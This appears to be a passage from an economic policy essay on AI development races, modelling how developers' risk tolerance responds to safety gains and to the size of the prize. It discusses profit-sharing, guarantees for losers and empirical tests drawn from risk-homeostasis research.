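The more completely developers offset safety work, the more a government can lower the risk by reducing what they stand to gain. If θ is 1, halving the danger leaves a 10% risk unchanged, while halving the prize lowers it to 5%. At θ = 2, either measure lowers the risk to 7.1%. At θ = 4, halving the danger lowers it to 5.9% and halving the prize lowers it to 8.4%. Anyone who doubts the value of safety research because they expect companies to use up every safety gain by moving faster therefore has good reason to favor profit-sharing, which reduces the prize.

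The risk a company will run depends on V/L, not on V alone. A tax that took half of everything a company owned and earned would halve both, so a company that cared only about money would run the same risk as before. To slow the company down, a policy has to reduce the extra reward for speed without reducing what the company keeps by being careful, for example by sharing the winner's profits among all surviving developers.

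Protecting the losers of a race also lowers the risk developers accept, because part of V is the wish to avoid defeat. Suppose this wish accounts for 40% of the reward for speed, and a government removes it by guaranteeing that developers who come second can stay in business. With θ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 10% to 7.7%. It falls slightly further because a catastrophe would also destroy the value of the guarantee.

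Wilde's work on accidents suggests rewarding caution directly. Wilde concluded that economic conditions influence how much risk people accept, and reviewed programmes that use economic incentives to reduce accidents at work and on the road. Governments could do something similar with AI, perhaps by reserving large public contracts for developers that stay below a limit on risk. The reward would have to grow with the private prize, or it would soon be too small to matter.

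### How to tell a fixed tolerance from a moving one

Watching how developers respond to safety improvements is not enough, as the table shows.

| Developer | Danger halves | Prize doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Held to a fixed limit | Speed doubles, risk stays the same | No change |
| Moving tolerance, θ = 1 | Speed doubles, risk stays the same | Speed and risk double |
| Moving tolerance, θ = 2 | Speed rises 41%, risk falls 29% | Speed and risk rise 41% |
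| Already at top speed | Speed stays the same, risk halves | No change until it can buy more chips |

The developers in the first two rows respond identically to safer technology, so we can distinguish them only by how they respond to a change in the prize. Hoyes and colleagues similarly argue that road studies measuring driving before and after a safety measure can never show whether people have a target level of risk or whether changing the benefits would shift it.

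Their own experiment shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. They put 70 people in a driving simulator and made overtaking more dangerous by speeding up the cars ahead. Participants made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer vehicles, so they more than offset the added danger. But faster cars ahead also give drivers less reason to overtake, an objection the researchers acknowledge, so the test raised the danger and lowered the benefit of taking a risk at the same time. To separate the two effects, a laboratory version of the AI race would need four groups, with every combination of high and low danger and large and small prizes.

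Outside the laboratory, the most useful tests would be events that change what one company stands to gain without affecting its technology or its rivals. For instance, when OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' returns in 2025, the change made a very large success more valuable to them without making its models more dangerous. If OpenAI had then shortened its safety tests while similar companies had not, that would have been some evidence that its risk tolerance had moved with the prize. One case could not settle the matter, because so much else changed that year, but several such cases might.

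Researchers would need to measure both speed and risk. They could measure speed by the share of computing power that goes to capability research, or by the time between the end of training and release. The risk estimates should come from the same outside assessors using the same methods throughout, because excitement about a larger prize can distort a company's own estimates.

Before seeing a new model's test results, companies could record the highest risk they would accept and give the figure to an auditor. Several years of these figures would show whether the limit rose with the company's prospects. The best evidence for a fixed tolerance would be a company turning down an extremely valuable launch because the risk was slightly above a limit it had set when it had much less to gain.
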